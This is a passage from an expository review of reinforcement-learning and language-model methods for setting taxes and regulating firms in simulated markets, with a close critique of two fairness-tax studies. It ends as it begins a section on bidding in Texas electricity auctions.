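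The theorem requires profits that change smoothly and a matrix that has an inverse. It does not help with firm A, whose price drops from 5.54 to 3.25 when the tax on its fairness bracket passes about 4.05%. The derivative of firm A's price with respect to the tax is zero below that rate and does not exist at it.

The formula also requires information that current prices and sales do not contain. Suppose the monopolist still sells 4 units at a price of 6, but its demand has a constant elasticity of 1.5, so that each 1% rise in price loses about 1.5% of sales. With a cost of 2, its best price is still 6, and the slope of demand at that price is also unchanged. But a tax of 1 now raises the price to 9 instead of 6.5. The total effect of a small tax is then 4 − 4 × 3 = −8, so the tax hurts consumers, whereas it helped them in the earlier example. A regulator that knew the firm's cost, price,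 sales and local demand slope would still not know whether to tax it.

A regulator can learn by experiment, changing the tax slightly, waiting for the firm to settle, and comparing the results. *Learning-Based Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking with Application to Demand-Side Energy Management* (2026) applies this idea to an electricity distributor that sets tariffs without knowing its customers' preferences. The method improves the tariff steadily but slowly, because each update takes repeated exchanges with the customers. In simulation, adding a learned model of customers' reactions made the method several orders of magnitude faster.

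### Nested learning

Gerstgrasser and colleagues let firms respond to a policy before scoring the regulator. Each training episode has two phases. In the first, simulated firms learn from scratch how to behave under the policy, and the regulator receives no reward. In the second, the simulation freezes the firms' behaviour, runs the market again and scores the regulator. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy before the next episode.

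This construction is called a Stackelberg POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a single decision-maker who sees only part of the situation. Here the firms' learning is part of the regulator's environment. The firms respond to every policy with the same learning procedure from the same starting point, so the regulator's problem stays fixed while it learns.

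Their theorem states that every policy the regulator could commit to has a counterpart in the combined problem with the same expected score, and vice versa. So an optimal solution to the combined problem is also an optimal commitment against firms that respond by the specified procedure. The firms may use reinforcement learning, or try each price on a fixed list and keep the most profitable one, and they need not reach an equilibrium.

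The theorem requires the procedure to learn about the policy only by querying what the regulator would do in particular situations, to stop after a limited number of queries, and to start each time with no information about earlier policies. It doesn't cover a firm that keeps its price down this year to get a lower tax next year.

The regulator faces a restriction too. Its action may depend on what it observes in the market but not on whether the firms are still learning. This restriction serves as commitment, because without it the regulator could show the firms a generous policy during the response phase and switch to a harsh one when scoring began.

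The theorem guarantees that the combined problem has the right answer, but it doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it. In one test, two buyers competed for an item, and each sent one of two messages before the seller decided whom to approach and at what price. When each buyer had two possible valuations, all 25 training runs reached the highest possible welfare of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the best scheme without messages. With five possible valuations, five of the 25 runs reached the highest possible welfare at some point, but none was still at that level when training ended.

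Gerstgrasser and colleagues also use a small game to show how the algorithm fails if it learns only from the reward phase. The leader plays 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. The follower sees one draw and copies it. The leader then draws again and receives twice the follower's action minus its own second draw. Per unit, raising x changes the leader's expected reward by −1 directly and by +2 through the follower's response, so the leader should raise x. An algorithm that ignores the response phase estimates only the −1 and lowers x.

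Nested learning is slow because firms have to learn from scratch for each policy. In one test, the regulator is an online platform that does not know its two sellers' costs, and a single training run takes 20,000 complete seller responses. If the policy involves no randomness, the simulation can save time by storing its results and reusing them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also save time by training one follower in advance on many different policies, so that it can respond to a new one after a few queries. So far, they have done this only with a single follower, not with competing firms.

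### Concurrent training

Letting the regulator and everyone it regulates learn at the same time takes less computation. The best-known example is the AI Economist, a project led by researchers at the software company Salesforce between 2020 and 2022. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulate four or ten workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. At the start of each tax year, a planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the workers. It sees market prices, trades, inventories and past incomes, but not the workers' skills.

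Zheng and colleagues call the joint learning problem "highly unstable". A change in tax rates alters what workers should do, and the workers' experiments disturb the planner's measurements. A worker who faces high taxes before learning to earn anything may also end up doing nothing.

Their solution was to train in stages. Workers first learned without taxes for tens of millions of steps, while the penalty for effort rose gradually. The second stage, which lasted a billion steps, introduced taxes with a maximum rate of 10% and raised that maximum over the first 27 million steps. Early in this stage, the planner received a large bonus for acting randomly, so workers experienced many different tax schedules before the planner focused on optimising them.

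The random taxes are important for measuring the response effect. Workers see the current tax rates and learn a rule for turning them into actions. If that rule is accurate over a wide range of rates, the planner can change a rate and observe the response in the same simulated year, without retraining the workers. But if workers have only seen rates near 20%, their response to a 60% rate is little better than a guess, and the planner learns from it.

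In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the planner reproduced the optimal tax rates given by the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula. In the richer economy with four workers, it outperformed the formula by over 8% on a measure of total utility that favours low earners, and by over 12% on the product of equality and productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The planner still outperformed the formula even though high earners learned to shift income between tax years to reduce their tax bills.

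The formula did worse partly because workers affect one another. It requires an estimate of how strongly income responds to taxes. A regression on the simulated data gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to trade. When the tax on the most skilled builder rose, that worker bought less wood and stone, and the workers who sold them earned less. The same problem appears on a small scale with the two price-setting firms above, where one firm's response is ½ on its own but ⅔ when both react.

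Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) got worse results from concurrent training in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the planner on a smaller map, where it did not beat the US federal tax schedule even with staged training. They suspect that suddenly introducing taxes destabilised learning and that the extra settings are hard to tune. Four runs per method are too few to show how often the approach fails, but the results suggest that the original success depended on careful tuning.

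### Differentiating through the firms' learning

Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a regulator credit at the wrong time. Their clearest example is a game called Escape Room, in which five players can each earn 10 by leaving through a door, but the door works only if two others pull a lever and lose 1 each. A designer can pay players up to 2 for an action. The best plan is to pay two players slightly more than 1 each to pull the lever, for a total of about 26 after subtracting the payments.

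Players respond to a payment only after learning from it over many later episodes. An ordinary learning algorithm evaluates the payment by the results of the episode in which the designer made it, before the players have changed their behaviour. The algorithm solved the game in one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed that Yang and colleagues had used to tune it.

Their alternative is a meta-gradient method: the designer calculates how its incentives change the players' learning, and how that learning changes welfare. Write θ for the players' decision rules and η for the designer's. One round goes like this:

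1. The players act under the current incentives and record their rewards.
2. Each player i updates its rule from θᵢ to θ̂ᵢ. The size and direction of the update depend on η, because the rewards do.
3. The players act again with their new rules, and the designer measures welfare.
4. The designer works out how a slightly different η would have altered the updates, and through them the welfare it has just measured. It then adjusts η.

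The calculation in the last step is

dW/dη = Σᵢ (∂θ̂ᵢ/∂η)ᵀ (∂W/∂θ̂ᵢ) − dψ/dη,

where ψ is what the incentives cost. The sum is a response effect, but it covers only as much learning as the players did in that round. Yang and colleagues use one learning step per round in all their experiments.

That shortcut can bias the result. Suppose the monopolist learns by changing its price each period by a quarter of its marginal profit. A tax rise of 1 then raises its next price by 0.25 but eventually raises the price by 0.5. Looking one step ahead from a tax of zero, the regulator estimates a total effect of 4 − 4 × 0.25 = 3 instead of 2. If it keeps acting on such estimates, it settles at a tax of 4.8, above the best tax of 2.67. If it looks three steps ahead, it settles at 3.13.

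Yang and colleagues observed something similar when they applied the method to the AI Economist's simulated economy. In one run, the designer soon found taxes that nearly equalised incomes, and measured welfare rose sharply because workers had not yet started working less. Productivity then collapsed, but it recovered after the designer eventually changed the rates.

The meta-gradient designer reached the best possible result in Escape Room, including a version with ten players. In the simulated economy, it beat both concurrent training and the US tax schedule without staged training. When Yang and colleagues added staged training, it still beat concurrent training, but welfare dropped abruptly in one of the four runs.

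The main obstacle to using the method to regulate firms is that it requires access to each player's internal parameters and learning updates, which for a firm would mean its pricing software and the data it learns from. Yang and colleagues suggest training imitation models on observed behaviour instead. The regulator's calculation would then be only as accurate as these models, which would have to predict how firms change their prices as well as what they charge now.

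The method also misses any response that the firms fail to find. For example, Firm A stays at 5.54 if it tries only small price changes, so a regulator that differentiates through those changes will find no response to the tax, however high the rate.

### Tax schedules written by a language model

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model with fixed parameters as the planner. At the start of each tax year, the model receives a text summary of workers' incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedules so far. It then proposes a change of up to 20 percentage points to the rate in each tax bracket. The same model also simulates 100 workers, each with an invented biography, who choose how many hours to work.

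The planner does not calculate a response effect. It compares how well different schedules turned out, so it depends on workers having finished adjusting before the year ends. Karten and colleagues tested this by changing the length of the tax year:

| Steps per tax year | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The runs with longer tax years were also longer overall, so the planner had between 23 and 47 turns in every case. The improvement therefore seems to come from giving workers more time rather than giving the planner more attempts. Workers' utility stopped changing about 120 steps after a new schedule, which fits the plateau at 128.

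The planner's instructions also affected welfare. Removing the sentence that told it to return to schedules that had worked well lowered welfare by 21.9 percentage points, and removing the one that told it to try new schedules lowered it by 7 points.

In Karten and colleagues' detailed results, Saez-style tax schedules outperform the language-model planner, although the abstract reports that the planner improves on Saez's rates. With seven tax brackets, the language model raised welfare by 93% over the US schedule, while a grid search inspired by Saez's approach raised it by 114%. With three brackets, the schedule from Saez's formula also did better, but the formula had an advantage in that test because it started from the language model's schedule.

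These results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model that is far weaker than current ones. A planner using a current model might well do better, but it would still have to wait for workers to adjust. There is also some doubt about the workers' behaviour, because they share one underlying model and may respond to taxes the way its training text describes people responding.

### Responses that depend on the policy

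*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) turns the AI Economist's approach into a general framework. Followers learn rules that take the current policy as an input. The leader and the followers then take turns improving their rules, each treating the others' as fixed.

Holding a *rule* fixed is very different from holding an *action* fixed. Suppose the monopolist has learned to charge (12 + t)/2, where t is the tax. If the regulator raises the tax, the price rises under the same rule, and the regulator sees the total effect, including the firm's response. If the firm has only learned to charge 7, the price doesn't change, so the regulator sees only the direct effect and sets the tax too high.

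In their policy test, Evans and colleagues simulate a government that taxes households' income and wealth. The learned taxes gave higher welfare than no tax, with households working less, consuming more and saving less. The method approximates the equilibrium, and they do not claim to prove that it gets there. They advise giving the leader a much larger learning rate than the followers, but this looks like a slip, because their stated reason is to fit several follower updates into each leader update, which calls for a slower leader.

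*Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) proves a result about accuracy. In a Markov game, players' actions affect the situation they face next. The paper replaces exact best responses with softened ones, in which a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the action's expected long-run value. A higher α makes the player more likely to choose the best action.

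Softening smooths out sudden jumps. Suppose firm A chooses only between its two good prices, and α is 100. It picks the lower price about 6% of the time at a 3% tax, 46% at 4% and 92% at 5%. A regulator that tried a 3% tax would now have some evidence that a higher one might work.

The error bound depends on how strongly the players react to each other. Let d_F be the most that the follower's best policy can move per unit of change in the leader's, and d_L the same for the leader. He and colleagues assume that best responses are unique and that d_L × d_F is less than 1, so any disturbance shrinks as it passes back and forth. They also round policies to a grid that always has a point within a distance ε. After enough rounds, the distance between the learned leader policy and the equilibrium one is at most

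[(1 + d_L + 2n_L + 2d_L n_F) / (1 − d_L d_F) + 1] × ε,

where n_L and n_F are the numbers of actions available to the leader and the follower. The number of rounds required is the logarithm of 2/ε to the base 1/(d_L d_F).

For example, if each player has ten actions and both d_L and d_F are 0.5, the bound is 43ε. Two policies can never be more than 2 apart on this measure, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.047. Getting within 0.1 of the equilibrium requires an ε of about 0.0023 and only five rounds, but both players have to solve a full learning problem in each round. The bound does not cover firm A because its true best response jumps, so no finite d_F exists. He and colleagues show that adding a reward for randomness makes responses gradual but slightly changes the game.

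It also matters which equilibrium the bound refers to. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader allows for the followers' response. He and colleagues define it as the leader's best reply to a fixed follower policy. This definition accounts for the follower's response only if the follower's policy itself reacts to the leader's actions. If the monopolist's policy is just a price, the regulator in their equilibrium charges the highest tax it is allowed to set. A small error would then mean that the regulator had learned a tax very close to that maximum, which is the wrong tax.

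In the experiment, a utility sets per-unit and fixed charges for household electricity, and three aggregators manage solar panels and batteries on behalf of households. The utility learned to set higher fixed charges for richer households, and wholesale prices became less volatile.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods by what the regulator must observe, how many policies a training run goes through, and how the followers behave.

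| Method | What the regulator must observe | Scale of one training run | Assumed behaviour | Followers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | Market outcomes after firms have responded | 20,000 seller responses | Any fixed learning procedure that restarts for each policy | Buyers, sellers, video-game players |
| Concurrent (Zheng and colleagues) | Prices, trades, inventories, incomes | About 10 million tax years | Reinforcement learners that see current tax rates | Workers |
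| Meta-gradient (Yang and colleagues) | Followers' parameters and learning updates, or imitations of them | About 2 million tax periods | Learners that improve in small steps | Workers, game players |
| Language model (Karten and colleagues) | Incomes, utilities, past welfare | About 47 tax years | Workers who settle within a tax year | Workers |
| ADAGE (Evans and colleagues) | Average wealth, income and productivity | About 1,000 training iterations | Learners whose rules take the policy as an input | Households |
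| Softened responses (He and colleagues) | Followers' policies | About 33 tariff changes | Unique best responses that change gradually | Households, through aggregators |

The training runs are not directly comparable because the simulated economies differ so much in complexity. The language model needed few turns partly because its economy was simple, with workers choosing only their hours.

Most of these tests involve workers or households, not firms. A worker deciding how long to work does not usually have to guess what a few rivals will do, but competing firms do, and their prices may never settle, as the stepped profit tax example showed. In such a market, a method that runs until followers converge could run forever or be stopped at an arbitrary point in a cycle.

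One exception is *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025), which studies very large populations. In one test, the followers are identical firms making the same product, and the leader successfully steers their inventories. Mean-field methods replace thousands of separate agents with the overall distribution of their behaviour. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this reduces the number of interactions to compute from roughly the square of the number of agents to the number itself. But the approximation treats each firm as too small to affect the market, so it does not suit a regulator of two or three large firms.

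A regulator could not carry out most of this training in a real market. If it changed its policy once a quarter, 20,000 trials would take 5,000 years, and even the language model's 47 trials would take almost 12. It has to train in a simulator instead. The learning algorithm may not see the firms' costs and demand, but whoever builds the simulator has to supply them.

One solution is to train the policy on a range of possibilities. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, sellers have a cost of either 1 or 1.5, with equal probability, and the platform looks for one rule that works well on average. This is close to Baron and Myerson's approach to hidden costs. Another solution is to fit the simulator to data before training the policy. In a shorter version of *ADAGE*, Evans, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to a laboratory market in which prices fluctuated more than they would with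 perfectly rational participants. Their outer layer adjusted how rational the simulated participants were until the spread of prices matched that in the experiment.

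## What have learned fairness taxes achieved in simulated markets?

Most of the learning regulators described so far trained on simulated workers or households, but two linked studies by Thibodeau and colleagues simulate firms that set prices. In both, the regulator learns a profit tax whose rate depends on how evenly a firm sells to different groups of customers. The 2024 study, which supplied the example of firm A, covers four firms without competitors and reports 13% more welfare than if the firms had chosen to price fairly. The 2025 study covers competing insurers and lenders, and reports welfare gains of 11% and 15% over unregulated markets. These figures depend heavily on how the studies measure welfare, and the 13% also depends on a baseline that is too low for one firm.

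### Four firms without competitors

The regulator in the 2024 study sets a tax rate for each of the five fairness brackets and decides how to spend the revenue. It splits the money between discounts for group 1, which is less tolerant of high prices, and discounts for group 2. Both are paid in the next period. The regulator's score is each firm's after-tax profit multiplied by that firm's fairness, averaged over the four firms.

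Thibodeau and colleagues train the regulator with soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm that rewards some randomness in the learner's choices so that it keeps exploring. They train the three versions introduced earlier: a multi-armed bandit that sets one schedule for the whole run, a contextual bandit that observes the firms first, and a full RL agent that revises the schedule at every step. The table shows averages over 20 runs of each version, with standard errors for welfare.

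| | Fairness | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.41 | 2.77 | 1.21 |
| Firms regulate themselves | 0.76 | 2.40 | 1.82 |
| Multi-armed bandit | 0.72 | 2.25 | 1.64 ± 0.14 |
| Contextual bandit | 0.80 | 2.23 | 1.78 ± 0.09 |
| Full RL | 0.79 | 2.51 | 2.06 ± 0.15 |

Self-regulating firms choose the price that maximises profit times fairness, and they pay no tax. All three regulators learned to tax fairer firms less and to give about two-thirds of the revenue to group 1. This pattern was the same in every run, but the rates varied.

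Full RL, the contextual bandit and the self-regulating firms all did much better than no policy, but the ranking among them is less certain. Full RL achieved no more fairness than the contextual bandit, so its advantage over the bandit comes entirely from higher profit. Its lead over each of the other two is only about 1.6 standard errors. Thibodeau and colleagues also write that they show the best results in terms of welfare, but they don't explain what they chose from.

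### Where the 13% gain comes from

The welfare scores for individual firms show that one firm accounts for the entire gain.

| Firm | No policy | Self-regulating | Full RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.77 or 0.97 | 1.78 |
| C | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.15 |
| D | 2.61 | 2.92 | 3.23 |

Without firm B, the learned policy averages 2.12, slightly worse than self-regulation at 2.17. Firm B's baseline is also doubtful, because Thibodeau and colleagues report it as 0.97 in one table and 0.77 in another. The published baseline average of 1.82 matches the lower figure. With the higher figure, that average rises to 1.87 and the learned policy's gain falls from 13% to about 10%.

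The published demand curves support a welfare of 0.97 for firm B, at a price of about 8.05. Almost nobody in group 1 buys at that price, compared with 41% of group 2. But this is only a local peak, like those firm A faces. At a price of 2.10, 82% of group 1 and 98% of group 2 buy. Revenue is 1.88 and fairness 0.84, so welfare is 1.58. If firm B chose that price when regulating itself, the average for the four firms would be 2.02, and the learned policy's lead would be about 2%, far less than the standard error.

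The highest average of profit times fairness that the four firms can reach at any prices is 2.02, so no tax could beat that by changing prices alone. Any further gain has to come from the subsidy or from chance. The subsidy clearly had an effect, since Firm D earned 3.43 after tax under the learned policy, more than the 3.34 it could earn at most in a market without taxes or subsidies.

Thibodeau and colleagues also trained regulators that had no subsidy to give. Welfare then averaged 0.86 for the multi-armed bandit, 1.28 for the contextual bandit and 1.30 for full RL. The multi-armed bandit did worse than no policy, and the other two did only a little better. (Averaging the four firms' own scores gives 1.07, 1.36 and 1.39, which leads to the same conclusion.) Part of the problem is that the tax money disappears in this version. When Thibodeau and colleagues scored the regulator on profit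 before tax, the averages rose to 1.57, 1.63 and 1.70. So the taxes pushed prices in the intended direction, but the regulator set very high rates because taxing did not lower its score.

Firm C lost 31% compared with self-regulation and 23% compared with no policy. Its two groups respond to price in a similar way, and without a subsidy, its least costly way into the next fairness bracket is to raise its price from about 5.6 to 6.8, which would lose it customers in both groups. Cutting its price below about 1.9 would also work, but it would then earn only about half as much. Under the learned policy, its fairness averaged 0.58, just below the threshold of 0.60, and its after-tax profit fell from 2.87 to 2.00. Since the regulator pools the revenue from all four firms, firm C's tax may have paid for discounts to firm D's customers.

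### FairReplayBuffer

When a fairness tax succeeds, it creates a problem for the learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic learns from a replay buffer, which records what the regulator observed at each past step, which rates it set and how much welfare resulted. An ordinary buffer discards the oldest steps as new ones arrive. As firms become fairer, the buffer fills with steps from the upper brackets, and the regulator gradually forgets what it learned about the lower ones.

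The rates in those lower brackets still matter when no firm is paying them. Firm A keeps its fairer price only while the tax on the bottom bracket is high enough to make the old price unattractive. If the regulator lets that rate drift too low, firm A will return to the old price.

Thibodeau and colleagues' solution, FairReplayBuffer, labels each stored step with its fairness bracket and draws equally from every bracket during training. With five brackets, a batch of 250 steps would contain 50 from each. They compare it with an ordinary buffer by the shape of the resulting tax schedules, which does not establish how much the change adds to welfare. A drawback is that steps from rarely visited brackets tend to be old. The simulation redraws its demand curves every 50,000 steps, so the regulator may be learning from firms whose customers have since changed.

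### MarketSim's competing insurers and lenders

For the 2025 study, Thibodeau and colleagues built a simulator called MarketSim, in which firms compete for the same customers. Of every 1,000 customers, 200 have high incomes, 520 middle incomes and 280 low incomes. Each firm sets a separate price for each group. A customer in group i gets utility α − βᵢp from a firm's product, where α is the product's basic appeal, p is its price and βᵢ is the group's sensitivity to price. Each customer buys from one firm or buys nothing, and the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to that option's utility.

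The insurance market has two firms. Low-income customers are the most sensitive to price and the most expensive to cover, at 3.25 to 3.50 each compared with 2.25 to 2.50 for high-income customers. In the credit market, which has five lenders, high-income customers are the most sensitive to price because they can pay cash or borrow against their assets, but they are still much cheaper to serve. The income shares come from survey data. Thibodeau and colleagues explain why sensitivities and costs should differ between groups but do not estimate by how much. Without regulation, 13.7% of customers in the simulated insurance market go uninsured, compared with the 7.9% of working-age Americans they cite from census data.

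The tax starts from a linear schedule, in which a firm in bracket b, out of 20, pays

τ = 1 − b/20,

so the least fair firms pay 95% of their profit and the fairest pay nothing. The learning regulator can change any of these rates, but its score falls in proportion to the total change. This penalty keeps the schedule easy to read. It also takes over some of FairReplayBuffer's work, because rates in brackets that firms seldom visit stay close to the linear schedule instead of drifting.

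### From firm-level to market-wide fairness

The regulator in MarketSim cares about who is left out of the market altogether, but it can only tax individual firms. Thibodeau and colleagues prove that the firm-level tax still limits the market-wide gap between groups. A firm's gap is the largest difference between any two groups in the share that buys from it, and the market's gap is the largest such difference in the share that buys from no firm. If none of the n firms has a gap above ε, the market's gap is at most nε.

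The proof takes a few lines. Let sⱼ(i) be the share of group i that buys from firm j. Everyone who does not buy from some firm opts out, so the opt-out rate of group i is

1 − s₁(i) − s₂(i) − … − sₙ(i).

Subtracting the same expression for another group k cancels the ones and leaves the sum over firms of sⱼ(k) − sⱼ(i). Each of these n differences is at most ε in size, so their sum is at most nε. The sum also cannot exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities.

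The bound is nearly exact for the insurers but uninformative for the lenders. To find out how fair each market could become, Thibodeau and colleagues trained a regulator to maximise fairness alone. Each insurer then had a gap of 0.053, which gives a bound of 0.106, and the actual market gap was 0.105. The least fair of the five lenders had a gap of 0.237. Five times that is more than 1, so the bound allows any outcome. The actual market gap was 0.209. The bound ignores that firms' gaps can partly cancel when some firms sell mainly to one group and others to another.

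An appendix gives a "tighter" bound that holds with high probability, based on Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent random quantities. At 95% confidence, it is tighter than nε only with eight or more firms, so it does not help with five lenders. It also treats the firms' gaps as independent, although a customer who leaves one lender often goes to another. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum strays from its expected value, so the bound works only if the gaps average out to zero, which they would not if every firm neglected the same group.

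The converse does not hold, because a market can be fair overall even when its individual firms are not. Thibodeau and colleagues describe a market in which 20% of each group opts out, so market-wide fairness is perfect, but each of the two firms serves mainly one group. A tax on each firm's own fairness gap would penalise both. Such a tax could therefore penalise a lender that specialises in low-income borrowers, even if those borrowers could not get a loan elsewhere.

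### Results in insurance and credit

Thibodeau and colleagues compare the learned tax with no regulation, with the linear schedule, and with a cartel in which all firms jointly maximise profit. They measure after-tax profit as a share of what the cartel earns. Fairness is 1 minus the market-wide gap, and welfare is profit times fairness.

| | Profit | Fairness | Opt-out rate | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
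| **Insurance** | | | | |
| No regulation | 0.697 | 0.821 | 13.7% | 0.572 |
| Linear tax | 0.642 | 0.895 | 12.0% | 0.575 |
| Learned tax | 0.707 | 0.895 | 12.1% | 0.633 |
| Cartel | 1 | 0.851 | 33.5% | 0.851 |
| **Credit** | | | | |
| No regulation | 0.630 | 0.660 | 17.3% | 0.416 |
| Linear tax | 0.551 | 0.712 | 15.9% | 0.392 |
| Learned tax | 0.622 | 0.767 | 21.8% | 0.477 |
| Cartel | 1 | 0.709 | 39.5% | 0.709 |

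In the insurance market, the learned tax was no fairer than the linear one. The linear schedule already reached a fairness score of 0.895, the highest the fairness-maximising regulator could achieve. The learned tax scored higher overall because firms kept more profit. Thibodeau and colleagues explain that prices were similar under both taxes and that the learned schedule taxed insurers less in the brackets where they ended up.

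Lower tax rates probably account for only about half of the difference. If the insurers' own gaps were again about 0.053, the linear schedule taxed them at 5%. Abolishing that tax would raise their profit from 0.642 to 0.676, still short of 0.707. The rest must come from higher profits before tax. The insurers earned more under the learned tax than in the unregulated market, where they paid no tax.

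Thibodeau and colleagues suggest that the tax acts as an "implicit coordination device" that brings firms closer to the profits of a cartel without an agreement. The tax may do this by discouraging undercutting. An insurer that cuts its price for high-income customers attracts more of them, which widens its gap and can push it into a bracket with a higher rate. This gives both insurers a reason not to cut that price. Consistent with this, more high- and middle-income customers opted out under the learned tax than without regulation, while fewer low-income customers did.

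In the credit market, the learned tax was fairer than the linear tax. It covered about 82% of the distance between the unregulated market and the fairest outcome found, compared with 40% for the linear tax. But the share of people without a loan rose from 17.3% to 21.8%. Low-income customers opted out less often, so the increase came entirely from the high- and middle-income groups, which make up 72% of the population. Their opt-out rate must have risen by more than 6 percentage points on average. Much of the improvement in fairness therefore came from better-off customers borrowing less. The linear tax had the fewest opt-outs of the four and the lowest welfare score.

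### What the welfare measure leaves out

The cartel gets the highest score in both markets, even though it more than doubles the number of people who buy nothing. It earns the most profit by definition, and it also scores higher on fairness than the unregulated market because it drives away customers from every group. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge this problem and include the cartel only as an upper limit on profit. But the regulator they train maximises the same score, so it can do better by helping firms raise their prices.

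The monopolist from the earlier examples illustrates the problem. If all its customers belong to one group, fairness is always 1 and welfare equals profit. The score is therefore highest at the monopoly price of 6, which leaves consumers with a surplus of 8. At a price of 2, which equals the cost, consumers would have a surplus of 32, but the score would be zero.

The baseline in the 2024 study has the same weakness. When firm C regulates itself, it raises its price from about 5.6 to 7.4. The share of people who buy falls from 27% to 17% in group 1 and from 75% to 51% in group 2. The gap between the groups narrows, so the firm counts as fairer, although both groups are worse off.

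Thibodeau and colleagues suggest using differences in consumer surplus as an alternative measure of fairness. In a logit model with an option to buy nothing, a group's surplus per person follows directly from its opt-out rate:

surplus = −ln(opt-out rate) / β.

A group's surplus falls by 13% if its opt-out rate rises from 17.3% to 21.8%, as in the credit market overall, and by 47% if the rate rises to 39.5%, as under the cartel. In insurance, fewer people opted out under the learned tax, but consumers as a whole may still have lost. High-income customers are much less sensitive to price than low-income customers, so a change in their opt-out rate reflects a larger change in money. A 10% rise in their opt-out rate costs them 0.38 each, while a 10% fall for low-income customers is worth 0.13 each.

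Demand fairness comes from economic work that counts consumers' gains. *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) studies rules that limit how differently a seller may treat groups. With linear demand, requiring more equal demand always reduces social welfare. Requiring slightly more equal prices increases welfare, but pushing prices too close together can leave it lower than with no rule. The paper finds similar patterns numerically with other common demand models. Its seller obeys a constraint and does not compete or pay a tax, so the results do not carry over directly to MarketSim. They do suggest that the best fairness tax might be small, or even zero, if the regulator counted consumer surplus.

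Other recent work on fair pricing reports the effects on buyers separately. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) compares building fairness into the demand estimate with adding it later, when the seller sets prices. In one test, the two approaches reach the same level of fairness but leave consumers with different amounts of surplus, which a fairness score alone would not show. *Welfare Implications of Fair and Accountable Insurance Pricing* (2026) uses two French car-insurance datasets to measure how rules against unequal treatment of men and women affect drivers and insurers. Equalising prices widened the gap in markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs. This conflict could also matter in MarketSim, where low-income customers cost more to serve.

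### Do the simulated firms know that their prices affect their tax rate?

A tax that depends on fairness changes a firm's price only if the firm takes that dependence into account. If the firm treats its tax rate as fixed, the tax is a flat profit tax, which leaves the firm's best price unchanged. Thibodeau and colleagues' description of MarketSim is ambiguous about whether firms take the dependence into account.

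In their equations, firm j maximises its profit times (1 − τ), where τ is the tax rate for the firm's fairness bracket. Fairness depends on prices, so this could mean that the firm considers how each possible price would change its rate. But their algorithm fixes each firm's rate before the firm chooses new prices. A firm that followed the algorithm literally would charge the same prices as in the unregulated market.

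The results suggest that the firms do take the brackets into account. Thibodeau and colleagues report lower prices for low-income customers under both taxes, and fairness in insurance rose from 0.821 to 0.895. A flat profit tax could not have produced these changes. Their choice of search method also points to the brackets. They chose it because of "jump discontinuities" in the firms' problem, which they attribute to consumer choices, but logit demand changes smoothly with price, so only the tax brackets create jumps. The equations for the 2024 study are similarly ambiguous because the rate appears simply as τ. However, firm A's fairness rose from 0.08 to 0.73 under full RL even without a subsidy, so the firm must have been responding to the tax schedule.

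The order of events would matter even more in a real market. A tax authority would probably have to observe a firm's sales for a year before calculating its fairness. If the authority applied the resulting tax rate to the following year's profit, as the algorithm's order implies, a myopic firm would ignore the tax. The tax would work only on firms that considered next year's rate when setting this year's prices. If the authority applied the rate to the same year's profit, even a myopic firm would have a reason to respond, provided it could predict its own fairness score.

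### A policy set once

In MarketSim, the regulator sets a tax schedule, the firms compete until their prices settle, and the game ends. Thibodeau and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the regulator ignores everything after the current step, and they leave taxes that change over time to future work. The simulator therefore compares schedules once firms have adjusted. It does not test whether prices would settle if the regulator kept revising the schedule, or whether firms would try to influence the next revision.

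The full RL regulator in the 2024 study revises its taxes at every step, but under very favourable conditions. Each firm immediately finds its best response, has no rivals to react to and does not try to influence future taxes. Even if the welfare gain were well established, it would not show that frequent revisions work when firms adjust slowly or compete with one another.

Independent tests would help, but access to the code is uneven. A master's thesis based on the same experiments as the 2024 study gives the address of a public repository and repeats both baseline figures for firm B. Thibodeau and colleagues call MarketSim open-source, but they promise to release its code only once the paper is accepted. They last revised the MarketSim paper on 4 June 2025, five days after posting it. Lead author Jesse Thibodeau's page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists only these two papers.

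## Do real firms reprice as the models assume?

The firms in Thibodeau and colleagues' simulations finish adjusting before the regulator moves again. Economists can seldom check whether real firms do the same, because they can see a firm's prices but not its costs. They usually assume that the firm maximises profit and infer its costs from its prices. Electricity is an exception because fuel prices are public and engineers know how much fuel each plant burns. A researcher can therefore work out what a power company should have charged to maximise profit and compare that with its actual price.

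### Bidding for power in Texas

In the early 2000s, Texas power companies sold most of their electricity under private contracts. The other 2–5% went through an hourly auction that covered last-minute changes in demand. Each company submitted a schedule of how much more or less power it would produce at each price, and all successful bidders received the same price.

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied the weekday early-evening auctions from September 2001 to January 2003. They calculated which schedule would have earned each company the most, given its costs and its rivals' actual bids. They scored each company's profit on a scale from 0% (staying out of the auction) to 100% (the best schedule).

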